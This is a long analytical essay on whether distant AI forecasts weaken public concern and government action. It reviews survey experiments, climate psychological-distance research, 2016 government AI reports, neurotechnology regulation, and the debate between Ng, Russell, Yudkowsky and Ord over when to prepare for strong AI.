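Long deadlines could delay action even if concern stays the same. In a small experiment published in 2010, Shu and Gneezy gave people gift certificates for a pastry shop that expired after either three weeks or two months. Of the people given two months, 68% expected to use the certificate but only 6% did, compared with 50% and 31% of those given three weeks. The people with the longer deadline hadn't lost interest, but they seem to have assumed that there would always be a better day to go.

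A forecast for AI differs from an expiry date because nobody has told the public what to do before the forecast date. The comparison works better for a ministry with a specific task, such as rewriting a school curriculum, than for a citizen who has heard a prediction on the news.

### An experiment with three dates for AI

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the claim on AI. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no timeline.

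Everyone then estimated when machines would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and rated their worry about job loss. They also said how much they supported several policies, including a universal basic income, limits on automation, and public money for retraining.

Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies, according to the paper's abstract, which UC Merced reproduces. If distance reduced concern, the people who read about 2060 should have worried less than those who read about 2026. Taken together, the three groups that read a prediction were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

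UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article about the study, adds that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The article also says shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract or the 2060 result. The abstract is more reliable because the researchers wrote it.

If the experiment's groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. With groups that large, the experiment would detect a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small, about 94% of the time. It would detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations only about 14% of the time. The date may therefore have had a slight effect that Menon and Zhang missed, but probably not one strong enough to explain why a whole society would ignore a technology.

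The 2060 result also doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text raised it by 0.09. In groups of 610, only the first increase would be statistically significant, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Testing several texts and outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

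### Did people believe the dates?

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have worked best because people found it more credible. In March 2024 the end of 2026 was less than three years away, and a nurse who saw no robots on her ward could reasonably dismiss the idea that AI would replace her by then. If so, a near date makes the event feel closer but the prediction less believable. These effects could cancel out, in which case the experiment would show no effect of the date even though distance matters.

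There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The American public's median date for human-level AI in the 2018 survey was also 2026, so the year was not obviously absurd to everyone. Credibility also can't fully explain why a date of 2060 would make people worry about losing their jobs, because many of them will have retired by then. Someone aged 40 at the time of the survey will turn 76 that year. Those people may have been thinking of their children, or any serious text about AI and jobs may be a little worrying whatever its date.

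Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. A follow-up could ask participants how likely they thought the prediction was and compare those who believed a near date with those who believed a distant one. A better version would also randomly vary the forecast's credibility, for example by attributing the same date to a panel of scientists or to a company selling AI.

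The texts also did little to change people's own expectations. According to UC Merced, people who read about fast progress predicted automation somewhat sooner, but their views on when job losses would occur did not change meaningfully. For example, a clerk who expected AI to take over her work in 2045 might read "2026" and now say 2043. The event would hardly feel closer to her, so she would have no reason to worry more. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of hearing a date, but much weaker evidence about the effect of believing it.

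Other research suggests that people's policy views rarely shift in response to news about automation. Zhang concluded in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (2025), Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues warn that experiments which prompt people to imagine losing their jobs to AI may not predict real behaviour. They cite Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 US presidential campaign on technological unemployment and won over few voters.

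The claim is also about people hearing for decades that a technology is decades away, which a single text can't reproduce. People might get bored with the subject or come to distrust anyone who raises it, and neither reaction would show up a few minutes after the first reading. The questionnaire also makes everyone think about AI, so it can't identify who would otherwise have forgotten about it. Menon and Zhang accept that a one-off survey can't track changes in a person's views.

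### Climate change and psychological distance

Psychologists have studied distance far more for climate change than for AI. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature that began with the plausible idea that people feel little urgency about climate change because they see it as a distant threat. Several studies did find that people who see it as distant are less concerned and less willing to act. A 2020 review by Maiella and colleagues found the same pattern in general, but some of the studies it covered found no link or the opposite one.

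Most of this evidence can't show whether people first became concerned about climate change or first saw it as near. Someone who joins a climate campaign will read more about floods and heatwaves, and may then come to see climate change as near. In that case, concern makes the threat seem nearer, and telling people that it is near might not make them any more concerned.

Van Valkengoed and colleagues went further in 2023, arguing that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, and that seeing it as distant does not necessarily make people do less about it. If the first point is right, distance can't be the main reason for inaction on climate change. That point is hard to apply to AI, because strong AI does not yet exist and is therefore harder to see as immediate than a heatwave. The second point is more relevant, because it concerns what people do when a threat does feel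 distant.

Keller and colleagues concluded in 2022 that researchers define and measure psychological distance inconsistently. One team may ask when the effects will arrive, and another whether they will hurt strangers or neighbours. So two studies of "distance" can have conflicting results without having tested the same thing.

The largest experiment found small benefits from reducing distance. In 2024 Vlasceanu and colleagues reported testing 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it by 2.3%, more than any other intervention. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%. No intervention led people to do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted.

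### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee's team tried to make climate change feel closer by having AI write letters as if from the future. They recruited US parents whose youngest child was 15 or under and showed all of them two possible versions of 2050, one with limited climate action and one with strong policies. One group read a factual report, another read letters from an unnamed person living in 2050, and a third read letters that seemed to come from their own child as an adult. For the third group's letters, parents entered the child's name, age, gender and location and chose an avatar.

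Both kinds of letter increased parents' empathic concern for future generations, but neither detectably changed support for a package of climate policies. Compared with the report, the letter from the parent's own child changed support by −0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and the share who did so was about 3 to 4 percentage points higher after a letter, but this difference could be due to chance.

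Of the 2,422 parents who passed the quality checks, the analysis covered only the 1,654 who opened both scenarios. These included 659 from the report group but only 480 from the group with letters from their own child. Parents who stayed to read two letters may have cared more about the climate to begin with, which would make the letters look more effective than they were. Because this possible bias favors the letters, the lack of an effect on policy support is more convincing.

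The letters may also have reduced their own effect by making a good outcome seem less likely. A parent who feels more for her grandchildren but has less hope for them could easily end up supporting the same policies as before. Powdthavee and colleagues did not vary the date either; every version described 2050. Their result shows that stronger feeling about a distant year need not lead to action, but it does not show that the year itself is unimportant.

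### The As-If Machine

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had more success by asking people to write the story themselves. Participants first answered questions about their lives. An AI system then wrote the opening of a story in which a particular event disrupted their life, and they continued it for about six minutes. When they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

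The first experiment, with 1,007 US adults, was about cuts to science funding. In the story, participants faced a 14-month wait for a medical specialist because the government had reduced its grants for training specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two control groups. One read an expert's story on the same general subject, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

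The table shows how much more the As-If Machine raised each measure than the control task did, in standard deviations:

| Topic | Control task | Closeness to one's own life | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

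The system made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy attitudes much more for satellites. One likely reason is that people knew less about satellites. In the science experiment, participants who were unfamiliar with science funding became 0.32 standard deviations more supportive than similar people who read the expert's story, while the effect on everyone else was close to zero. Science funding is also a more polarising issue, so more people may have had fixed opinions about it.

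Differences in measurement could explain part of the gap. Ashkinaze's team used two questions about policy in the first experiment and seven in the second, and chose the new ones partly to avoid scores that bunch at the top of the scale. Most Americans already support science in general, so scores on the first set may have had little room to rise.

How close the risk felt appeared to account for more than half of the system's effect on attitudes. But Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that they did not assign closeness at random, so they can't be sure it caused the change. People who write about a satellite attack for six minutes also learn what satellites do, which could increase support without making the risk feel closer.

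Neither experiment compared an early date with a late one, which is their main limitation as evidence about AI forecasts. The As-If Machine made risks feel closer by connecting them to the participant's work, family or health. A similar story about strong AI in 2060 might make it feel close without changing the date. If so, a technology's expected date is only one influence on how remote it feels, and perhaps not the strongest.

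### Experts who say AGI is too far away to worry about

Some AI experts give distance as a reason not to worry about AGI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. He defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Of those surveyed, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

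Agreement varied by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.18, people in industry 2.93 and AI safety researchers 1.86. There were at most about ten safety researchers, and Field recruited most of them through an AI safety fellowship. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied, so the 42% is a rough guide to opinion in the field.

People can agree with the statement and still care about the dangers. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both statements. Perhaps they thought that somebody should work on the problem but most people need not worry about it, or they were thinking of catastrophes that would not require AGI.

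It is also unclear whether distance is the reason for their lack of worry. Field found that experts who agreed with this statement also tended to hold other sceptical views, such as that people exaggerate the risks of AI. An expert who believes that AI will always be a controllable tool has no reason to worry whatever the date, and may say "too far away" because it is the easiest objection to give. A researcher could test this by asking each expert how worried they would be if AGI were certain to arrive in five years. Those who would still be unworried must have a reason other than distance.

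### Do distant and present dangers compete for concern?

Critics often say that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from harms that AI already causes. This argument depends on people having a limited capacity for worry. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the argument with 10,800 people in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

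The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. People worried much more about immediate harms whichever headlines they read. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, which carries the University of Zurich's account of the study, gives biased decisions and job losses as examples of immediate harms and says the participants lived in the United States and Britain.

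These results are good evidence that reading about a distant danger doesn't immediately displace concern about a present one. They are weaker evidence about whether present problems displace concern about a distant one, which would have to happen for people to forget strong AI because it is decades away. Hoes and Gilardi showed some people headlines about immediate harms, but they set out to test the effect of headlines about catastrophic ones.

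People's greater concern about present harms fits the idea that distance reduces concern, but it doesn't prove it. Besides being further away, catastrophe seems less likely and harder to picture than biased decisions to many people, and some know a person whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. A fairer comparison would describe the same harm, such as mass job losses, at different dates, as Menon and Zhang did.

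Ratings of concern are also a poor test of limited capacity, because a participant can give both dangers the top score. Concern may expand to cover new dangers even if reading time, news coverage and political effort cannot. An experiment could test this by giving people ten minutes and a choice of articles about present and distant dangers.

### How well each step holds up

A technology probably feels more remote to people who believe it will arrive later. This link is weak for forecasts in the news, because people often don't adopt the dates they read, and a personal story can make a risk feel close without changing its date.

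For AI, the second step, that remoteness reduces concern, has the weakest support. Discounting would produce a big difference in concern between 2026 and 2060, but Menon and Zhang found no sign of one. The climate studies that link distance with low concern are mostly correlational. An effect could still exist among people who really believe the date, such as the experts in Field's survey.

Surveys and experiments give different answers on the third step. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a nationally representative 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development. But raising concern does not reliably change what people support. Menon and Zhang's texts and the letters from 2050 raised concern without changing policy views, and only the satellite experiment produced a large change in support.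 All these experiments tried to increase concern, while the claim is about what happens when it fades. One worrying text might not lead a voter who has never favoured regulating AI to support it, but voters who already do could still lose interest if the subject disappeared for years.

None of these studies measured whether people kept thinking about the technology. Worry is not a reliable sign of this, because someone who tells a survey that they are very worried about AI may rarely think about it, and an engineer may think about strong AI every day without worrying.

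The few available figures on how often people think about the future suggest that they seldom think far ahead. Informed Comment (2020), a US blog, mentions a survey in which most Americans rarely thought about the future and only a few thought about the distant future. Similarly, in a 2017 survey by the Institute for the Future, a California research organisation, 53% of Americans said they rarely or never thought about what might happen in 30 years, and 27% said the same about five years ahead.

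Such figures show that people think less often about more distant periods, but not that a distant date makes them stop thinking about a subject. Most people may have little reason to think about any technology that doesn't affect them yet. Researchers could test whether the date matters by giving people different but equally credible dates for the same technology, then asking them at random moments over the following year what they had been thinking about. They could also record which news stories those people chose to read.

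## How have governments and institutions acted on distant dates?

In 2016, US officials gave a distant date as one of several reasons why the prospect of superintelligent AI should have little influence on policy, so their report doesn't show that the date alone stopped the government from acting. Governments paid much more attention to AI in 2023, but ChatGPT spread and experts began predicting earlier dates in the same months, so their effects are hard to separate. Chile, the OECD and UNESCO all adopted rules or guidelines on neurotechnology many years before specialists expect devices that enhance healthy people, which shows that governments and institutions don't always ignore distant technologies.

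### The White House report of 2016

In October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which officials from across the US government had drafted for the National Science and Technology Council. The report endorsed the consensus among private-sector experts that human-level AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, two of President Obama's senior advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. The report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

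They defended this conclusion mainly by arguing that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, rather than by citing the date. They said that if the government worked on the security, privacy and safety problems AI already caused, it would also build the capacity to handle more extreme ones later.

This argument depends on the date more than its wording suggests. It was plausible because officials assumed that superintelligence would arrive well after the "near-to-medium term". If they had expected it by 2020, they could hardly have thought that privacy rules and drone regulations were enough preparation.

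The officials still called for research on long-term capabilities and asked a government subcommittee to watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders. AI researchers had suggested several warning signs, such as a robot that could do the full range of housework, or a system that learnt to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French. A new administration took office three months later, so if officials did little monitoring afterwards, the distant date might not have been the cause.

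The officials' claim that strong AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years was also hard to reconcile with their own evidence. In a footnote, they said expert opinion ranged from 2030, then 14 years away, to centuries away. They also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, which gave a median date of 2040. Someone who sees an even chance within 24 years would rarely call arrival within 20 years very unlikely. The officials warned that such forecasts were highly uncertain, but uncertainty makes it harder to rule out early dates as well as late ones.

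Readers disagreed about whether the report did too little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, welcomed the report's support for long-term research and called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, suspected that officials had knowingly understated AI's importance to avoid alarming the public. If he was right, the report's cautious language does not reliably show what they believed about timing.

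Obama gave a political reason for concentrating on nearer problems. According to Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, he told *Wired* that most people worried about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity, the idea that machines will rapidly outstrip human intelligence.

### Stanford's hundred-year study

A month before the White House report, a panel of 17 experts published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and thought machines with their own long-term goals were unlikely in the near future.

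The panel opposed "more" or "stricter" regulation for its own sake. It wanted governments at every level to hire people who understood AI, and it wanted more money for research on fairness, security, privacy and AI's effects on society. It said that tough rules, if badly informed, could stifle innovation or drive it abroad. That objection would apply equally whether the technology was arriving next year or in 2060.

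The panel also doubted that superhuman robots were possible at all, so it is unclear how much of its lack of alarm came from the distant date and how much from disbelief. It would probably have given the same advice even if it had believed that such robots, if they ever came, would come early.

Timing had a clearer effect on what the panel studied. The committee that set its task asked about life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which excluded a machine that might arrive in 2040. A time limit like this can keep a subject off the agenda without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter.

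But the panel did say it was "not too soon" to debate how to divide the wealth AI might produce. It thought AI might eventually create wealth in a radically different way, with everyone entitled to a share. The study's founders also planned for at least a century of reports, with a new panel every five years, so each panel can correct the last one's assumptions about timing.

### Britain's House of Lords

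In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took a similar position in *AI in the UK* (2018), without relying on a date. The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, quotes the committee's summary in its response, *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). The committee had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". According to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), its main recommendation was to put ethics at the centre of AI's development and use.

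In the quoted passage, the committee judged many hopes and fears about AI to be implausible, calling them "out of kilter with reality", but did not name a year. The Entrepreneurs Network objected to the committee's omissions and thought superintelligence deserved more serious treatment.

In October 2016, a House of Commons committee gave another reason for holding back. It thought the field was too young for rules covering the whole AI sector, but it wanted scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to begin at once. A young technology is often distant too, but being young and being distant call for different responses. Regulators can't write a detailed safety test for a machine nobody has designed, even if they are sure it will arrive next year. They can still fund research into what such a test might measure.

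Helen Toner's remark about "long timelines" before ChatGPT is the clearest statement that a distant date led people to postpone work, but it comes from outside government. None of the American or British committees said anything so direct. To show that a date caused a government to do nothing, we would need something like a record of officials rejecting a specific proposal because the technology was too far off.

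### Local officials who expected no decisions

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,028 elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships. About half were surveyed in spring 2022, and a separate sample made up the other half in spring 2023. Across both samples, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and about a third thought it was likely. Just over half did not feel well enough informed to make such decisions.

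These officials did not think AI's effects were far away. Asked about 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance in their community and 48% expected it to reduce local jobs. Many seem to have expected AI to affect their town without expecting the council to do anything about it.

One likely reason is that half the municipal officials in the survey served places with no more than about 5,000 people. They may have assumed that the state or federal government would make the rules. The survey also limited officials to probabilities of 0%, 10%, 25%, 75%, 90% or 100%, so anyone who saw an even chance had to round up, round down or say they didn't know.

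Low expectations and lack of knowledge may also reinforce each other. An official who doesn't expect to make decisions about AI has little reason to study it, and one who knows little about AI may not realise that buying software to help the police or sort job applications is such a decision.

Hatz and colleagues also tested whether thinking about the distant future changed the officials' views. They asked a randomly chosen group to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might be alive in 2100. All the officials then rated AI's overall effect on the country up to that year. The prompt moved the average rating by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27). Like the experiments on the public, this result suggests that a short text does little. But the question measured whether officials expected good or bad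 effects, and they might have thought more about the subject without changing their answer.

### Neurotechnology: rules before enhancement

Chile and two international organisations made rules for neurotechnology roughly 20 years or more before the dates that specialists give for enhancing healthy people. In December 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on developing neurotechnology responsibly. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and information drawn from it. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025.

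The scientists who campaigned for such rules acknowledged that the technology might be far off. In 2017 the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the ethicist Sara Goering and colleagues published *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* in *Nature*. They wrote that devices linking brains to computers might take years or even decades to become part of daily life, but still called for protections straight away. Yuste later worked with Guido Girardi, the Chilean senator who championed the constitutional amendment.

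The campaigners could also point to headsets that companies were already selling, which record the brain's electrical activity, to people who wanted to meditate, play games or track their concentration. Doctors were testing implants in patients, which gave regulators another reason to think about safety and consent. A government could worry about who owned the brain recordings even if it did not believe that students would ever have memory chips.

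Chile's amendment soon proved useful against an existing product. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from Girardi. The headset did not enhance his intelligence, but the law that protected him might later apply to devices that could.

The OECD and UNESCO recommendations also deal mostly with present or near-term uses. The OECD asked governments and companies to protect personal brain data and anticipate misuse. UNESCO warned against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and advised against non-medical use by children, whose brains are still developing.

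These measures were probably easier to adopt than strict rules on AI would have been. Neither recommendation is legally binding, and Chile's amendment leaves the details to ordinary legislation. The neurotechnology industry was also much smaller than the AI industry, so governments had less investment to lose.

Neurotechnology is therefore strong evidence that a distant date doesn't stop governments from acting, but weaker evidence that they will prepare for something only because it may come one day. Chile dealt with a present problem in a way that could help with a later one, which is what the White House officials had recommended for AI. This approach has limits, since a right to control one's brain data doesn't settle whether an employer may prefer applicants with enhanced memories.

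### Did attention rise as the dates came closer?

Attention to AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. According to Hatz and colleagues, members of the US Congress proposed 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, up from about 35 in 2022, and 14 of the 191 became law. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% among local officials. The increase was largest among Republicans, from 43% to 68%.

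AI researchers brought forward their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) over much the same period, so this growth alone can't show whether closer dates or visible products mattered more. Comparing it with the years before and after helps a little:

| Period | Researchers' 50% date for HLMI | AI the public could see | Examples of government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to summer 2022 | 2061, then 2060 | Mostly narrow tools, such as translation | European Commission proposes the AI Act (2021) |
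| Summer 2022 to October 2023 | 2060, then 2047 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | More bills in Congress; President Biden's order on AI safety (October 2023) |
| October 2023 to early 2025 | 2047, then 2042 | More capable chatbots | EU adopts the AI Act (2024); President Trump revokes Biden's order (January 2025) |

The European Commission proposed a broad AI law when researchers still expected high-level machine intelligence around 2060, so governments can begin regulating even when the expected date is distant. After ChatGPT's release, EU negotiators added detailed duties for companies that make general-purpose models. In the United States, the change of president in 2025 mattered more than researchers' forecasts. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI while the date researchers expected was still getting closer.

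The new American laws also suggest that visible products mattered more than forecasts. States passed laws on police use of AI, profiling and fake images in political advertising. These uses already existed, so legislators could vote for all of the laws even if they believed human-level AI would never arrive.

The local officials' answers are less clear. Their expectations of AI's specific effects between 2025 and 2050 hardly changed from 2022 to 2023, so changes in those expectations don't seem to explain the rise in support for regulation. But the share who thought AI's overall effect up to 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues did not ask when the officials expected human-level AI.

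Some people gave a closer date as their reason for acting. When Geoffrey Hinton began warning about AI in 2023, he said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That July, OpenAI said superintelligence could arrive within the decade, set up a team to work on controlling it, and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in May 2024, although its chief executive continued to predict that superintelligence could be close.

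In Britain, faster AI progress has led to calls for action but not yet to a binding law on the most powerful models. On 3 February 2026, Lord Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, cited a scientific assessment finding that AI was improving faster than anticipated, and asked the government to set up an expert group to study the consequences (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister pointed to the existing AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*). A few days earlier, another speaker in Parliament had urged the government to consider a moratorium on superintelligent AI and an international agreement (Parallel Parliament).

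In a Lords answer on 26 January, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the British government noted that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it. It has not defended its caution by saying that superintelligence is decades away. Ministers also prefer to regulate most AI where people use it, such as in hospitals or banks, rather than regulate the underlying model. That preference could delay rules for the most powerful models even if ministers expected superintelligence within five years. In a debate on 8 January that Parallel Parliament reproduces, a speaker complained that the government had promised such rules and then "stalled", leaving companies unsure what to prepare for.

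Foreign policy experts expect governments to keep falling behind AI. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported their predictions for 2035. 5% expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI, and more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented. They were almost evenly divided on whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build the most advanced systems. This uncertainty will make it hard for governments to design rules, since an agreement that works for five companies may fail with fifty.

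A distant date probably doesn't explain the lag these experts predict, because they worry that AI is moving too fast for institutions to follow. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, so they evidently expect governments to respond more to a disaster than to a forecast. They may be wrong, and their expertise is in foreign policy rather than AI.

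## How much preparation does a distant and uncertain date call for?

When to start preparing for a technology depends on how long the preparation takes and how likely the technology is to arrive before the preparation is finished. A distant median date is therefore a poor reason to wait if the preparation is slow. In a worked example with the LEAP panel's probabilities and a 13-year programme, starting now is better than waiting ten years unless the programme costs more than about 55% of the loss it would prevent. Waiting looks better if the work could be done much faster later.

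### The argument for waiting

Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and then became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might overcrowd Mars in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. The full argument has four premises:

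1. Strong AI is decades away or more.
2. Nobody can do much useful work on it before knowing what form it will take.
3. Work on it now takes time and money away from present problems.
4. There will be enough warning to prepare later.

Ng has supported all four. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes him as saying of killer robots that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* (2016), Ng wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

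His position is milder than the Mars comparison suggests. According to Fortune (2016), he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject, but he didn't want to sit on one. He also thought AI developers should take responsibility for the jobs their systems destroy. His argument against preparing applies to machines that turn on people, not to machines that replace workers.

### Why a late date doesn't settle when to start

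PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports that in February 2026 Ng still thought it would be decades before AI could do any intellectual task humans can. Many experts on the LEAP panel would agree.

The best reply to dismissing superintelligence as distant is that its risks can still call for early preparation. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni reported that 67.5% of the researchers he had surveyed expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave that answer too, but thought work on the risks should begin well in advance. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

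Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), added that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. If deflecting it took 40 years, 2029 would be the last safe year to begin. Russell also imagined an alien civilisation emailing humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. In Time's account, humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply.

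A weakness of these comparisons is that the asteroid and the aliens are certain to arrive at a roughly known time, while strong AI might arrive in three years or never. And if the aliens were vastly superior, 50 years of preparation might achieve nothing, so the story shows only that people would try to prepare.

A stronger version of the reply uses probabilities. In a 2010 online discussion, one participant thought human-level AI was far beyond the ability of any current researcher and might be 50 years away. They agreed that urgent work would be justified if the wait were only 15 years, but saw only about a 5% chance that mainstream scientists had overlooked a large probability of superhuman AI that soon. Another participant replied that even if the median date was 2050, the chance of arrival within 15 years was high enough to make the work urgent.

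Those 15 years ended in 2025 without AI that met the strictest definitions, but the second participant had claimed only a substantial chance of such AI and so wasn't necessarily wrong. The two disagreed about more than the date, because the sceptic also thought the work was worth far less without concrete research directions, however soon AI might come.

### Preparing before anyone knows the form

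Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, argued that some useful work was already possible when Ng made his comparison. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) cited three papers that listed problems researchers could work on straight away. He said people should spend two hours trying to think of something to do before concluding that nothing can be done. He also said that people who really plan to start later should be able to say what they will do and when. If they can't, he suspects they are procrastinating.

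Russell thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because companies are already spending heavily to make AI more capable, while nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars. He compares this work to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

The best reply is that early designs may be wrong. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that large language models did not exist nine years earlier. A regulator writing detailed safety tests in 2016 would probably have written them for game-playing programs and driverless cars.

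A policy designed for the wrong date can also do harm. Ord gives the example of US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The limits may help the United States if transformative AI arrives soon, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry. By 2035, China would have had 13 years to do so, and the limits could have left it stronger than before.

One of Yudkowsky's own observations also supports waiting. In 2017 he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. He meant that AI could be closer than it feels to researchers struggling with today's tools. But if tools improve that fast, some safety research will also take much less work in five years.

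When to start therefore depends on the type of work. Detailed rules can wait, but training civil servants to understand AI, or collecting good data on which jobs are changing, would be useful for almost any kind of AI system.

### The cost to present problems

Ng is right that early work takes time away from other problems. A skilled researcher who spends a year on superintelligence can't spend that year on biased hiring software. Experiments suggest that people can worry about both kinds of danger at once, but it is harder to fund work on both.

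Russell replies that neglecting risks can destroy a technology's benefits too. He cites the nuclear power industry, which from 1991 to 2010 added about a tenth as much net capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of accidents, because high building costs also held nuclear power back. It is also better evidence for making existing systems safe than for working on the safety of systems that are decades away.

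A better reply is that society can put some of its effort into preparing without putting in all of it. Ng could sensibly spend his own career on speech recognition while a few hundred other people worked on controlling superintelligence. His remark about committees suggests that he might agree. It is harder to decide how many people should do that work, and an argument about Mars doesn't help with that decision.

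False alarms are another risk. Ord warns that if people name a year and it passes without incident, the public may dismiss them and everyone associated with them. He expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If strong AI then arrived in 2040, the people who had warned about it might have little influence left.

This is mainly a reason not to announce precise dates. A ministry that thinks AI might arrive by 2039 can start retraining teachers without telling anyone that AI will arrive by then.

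### Would a warning come in time?

The argument for waiting is strongest if people will recognise the danger early enough to respond. Yudkowsky doubts they will, and explains why with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students alone in the room responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10%.

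Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. He predicts that there will be no such alarm for AGI, because experts will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists.

He also argues that experts often can't tell when a breakthrough is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one.

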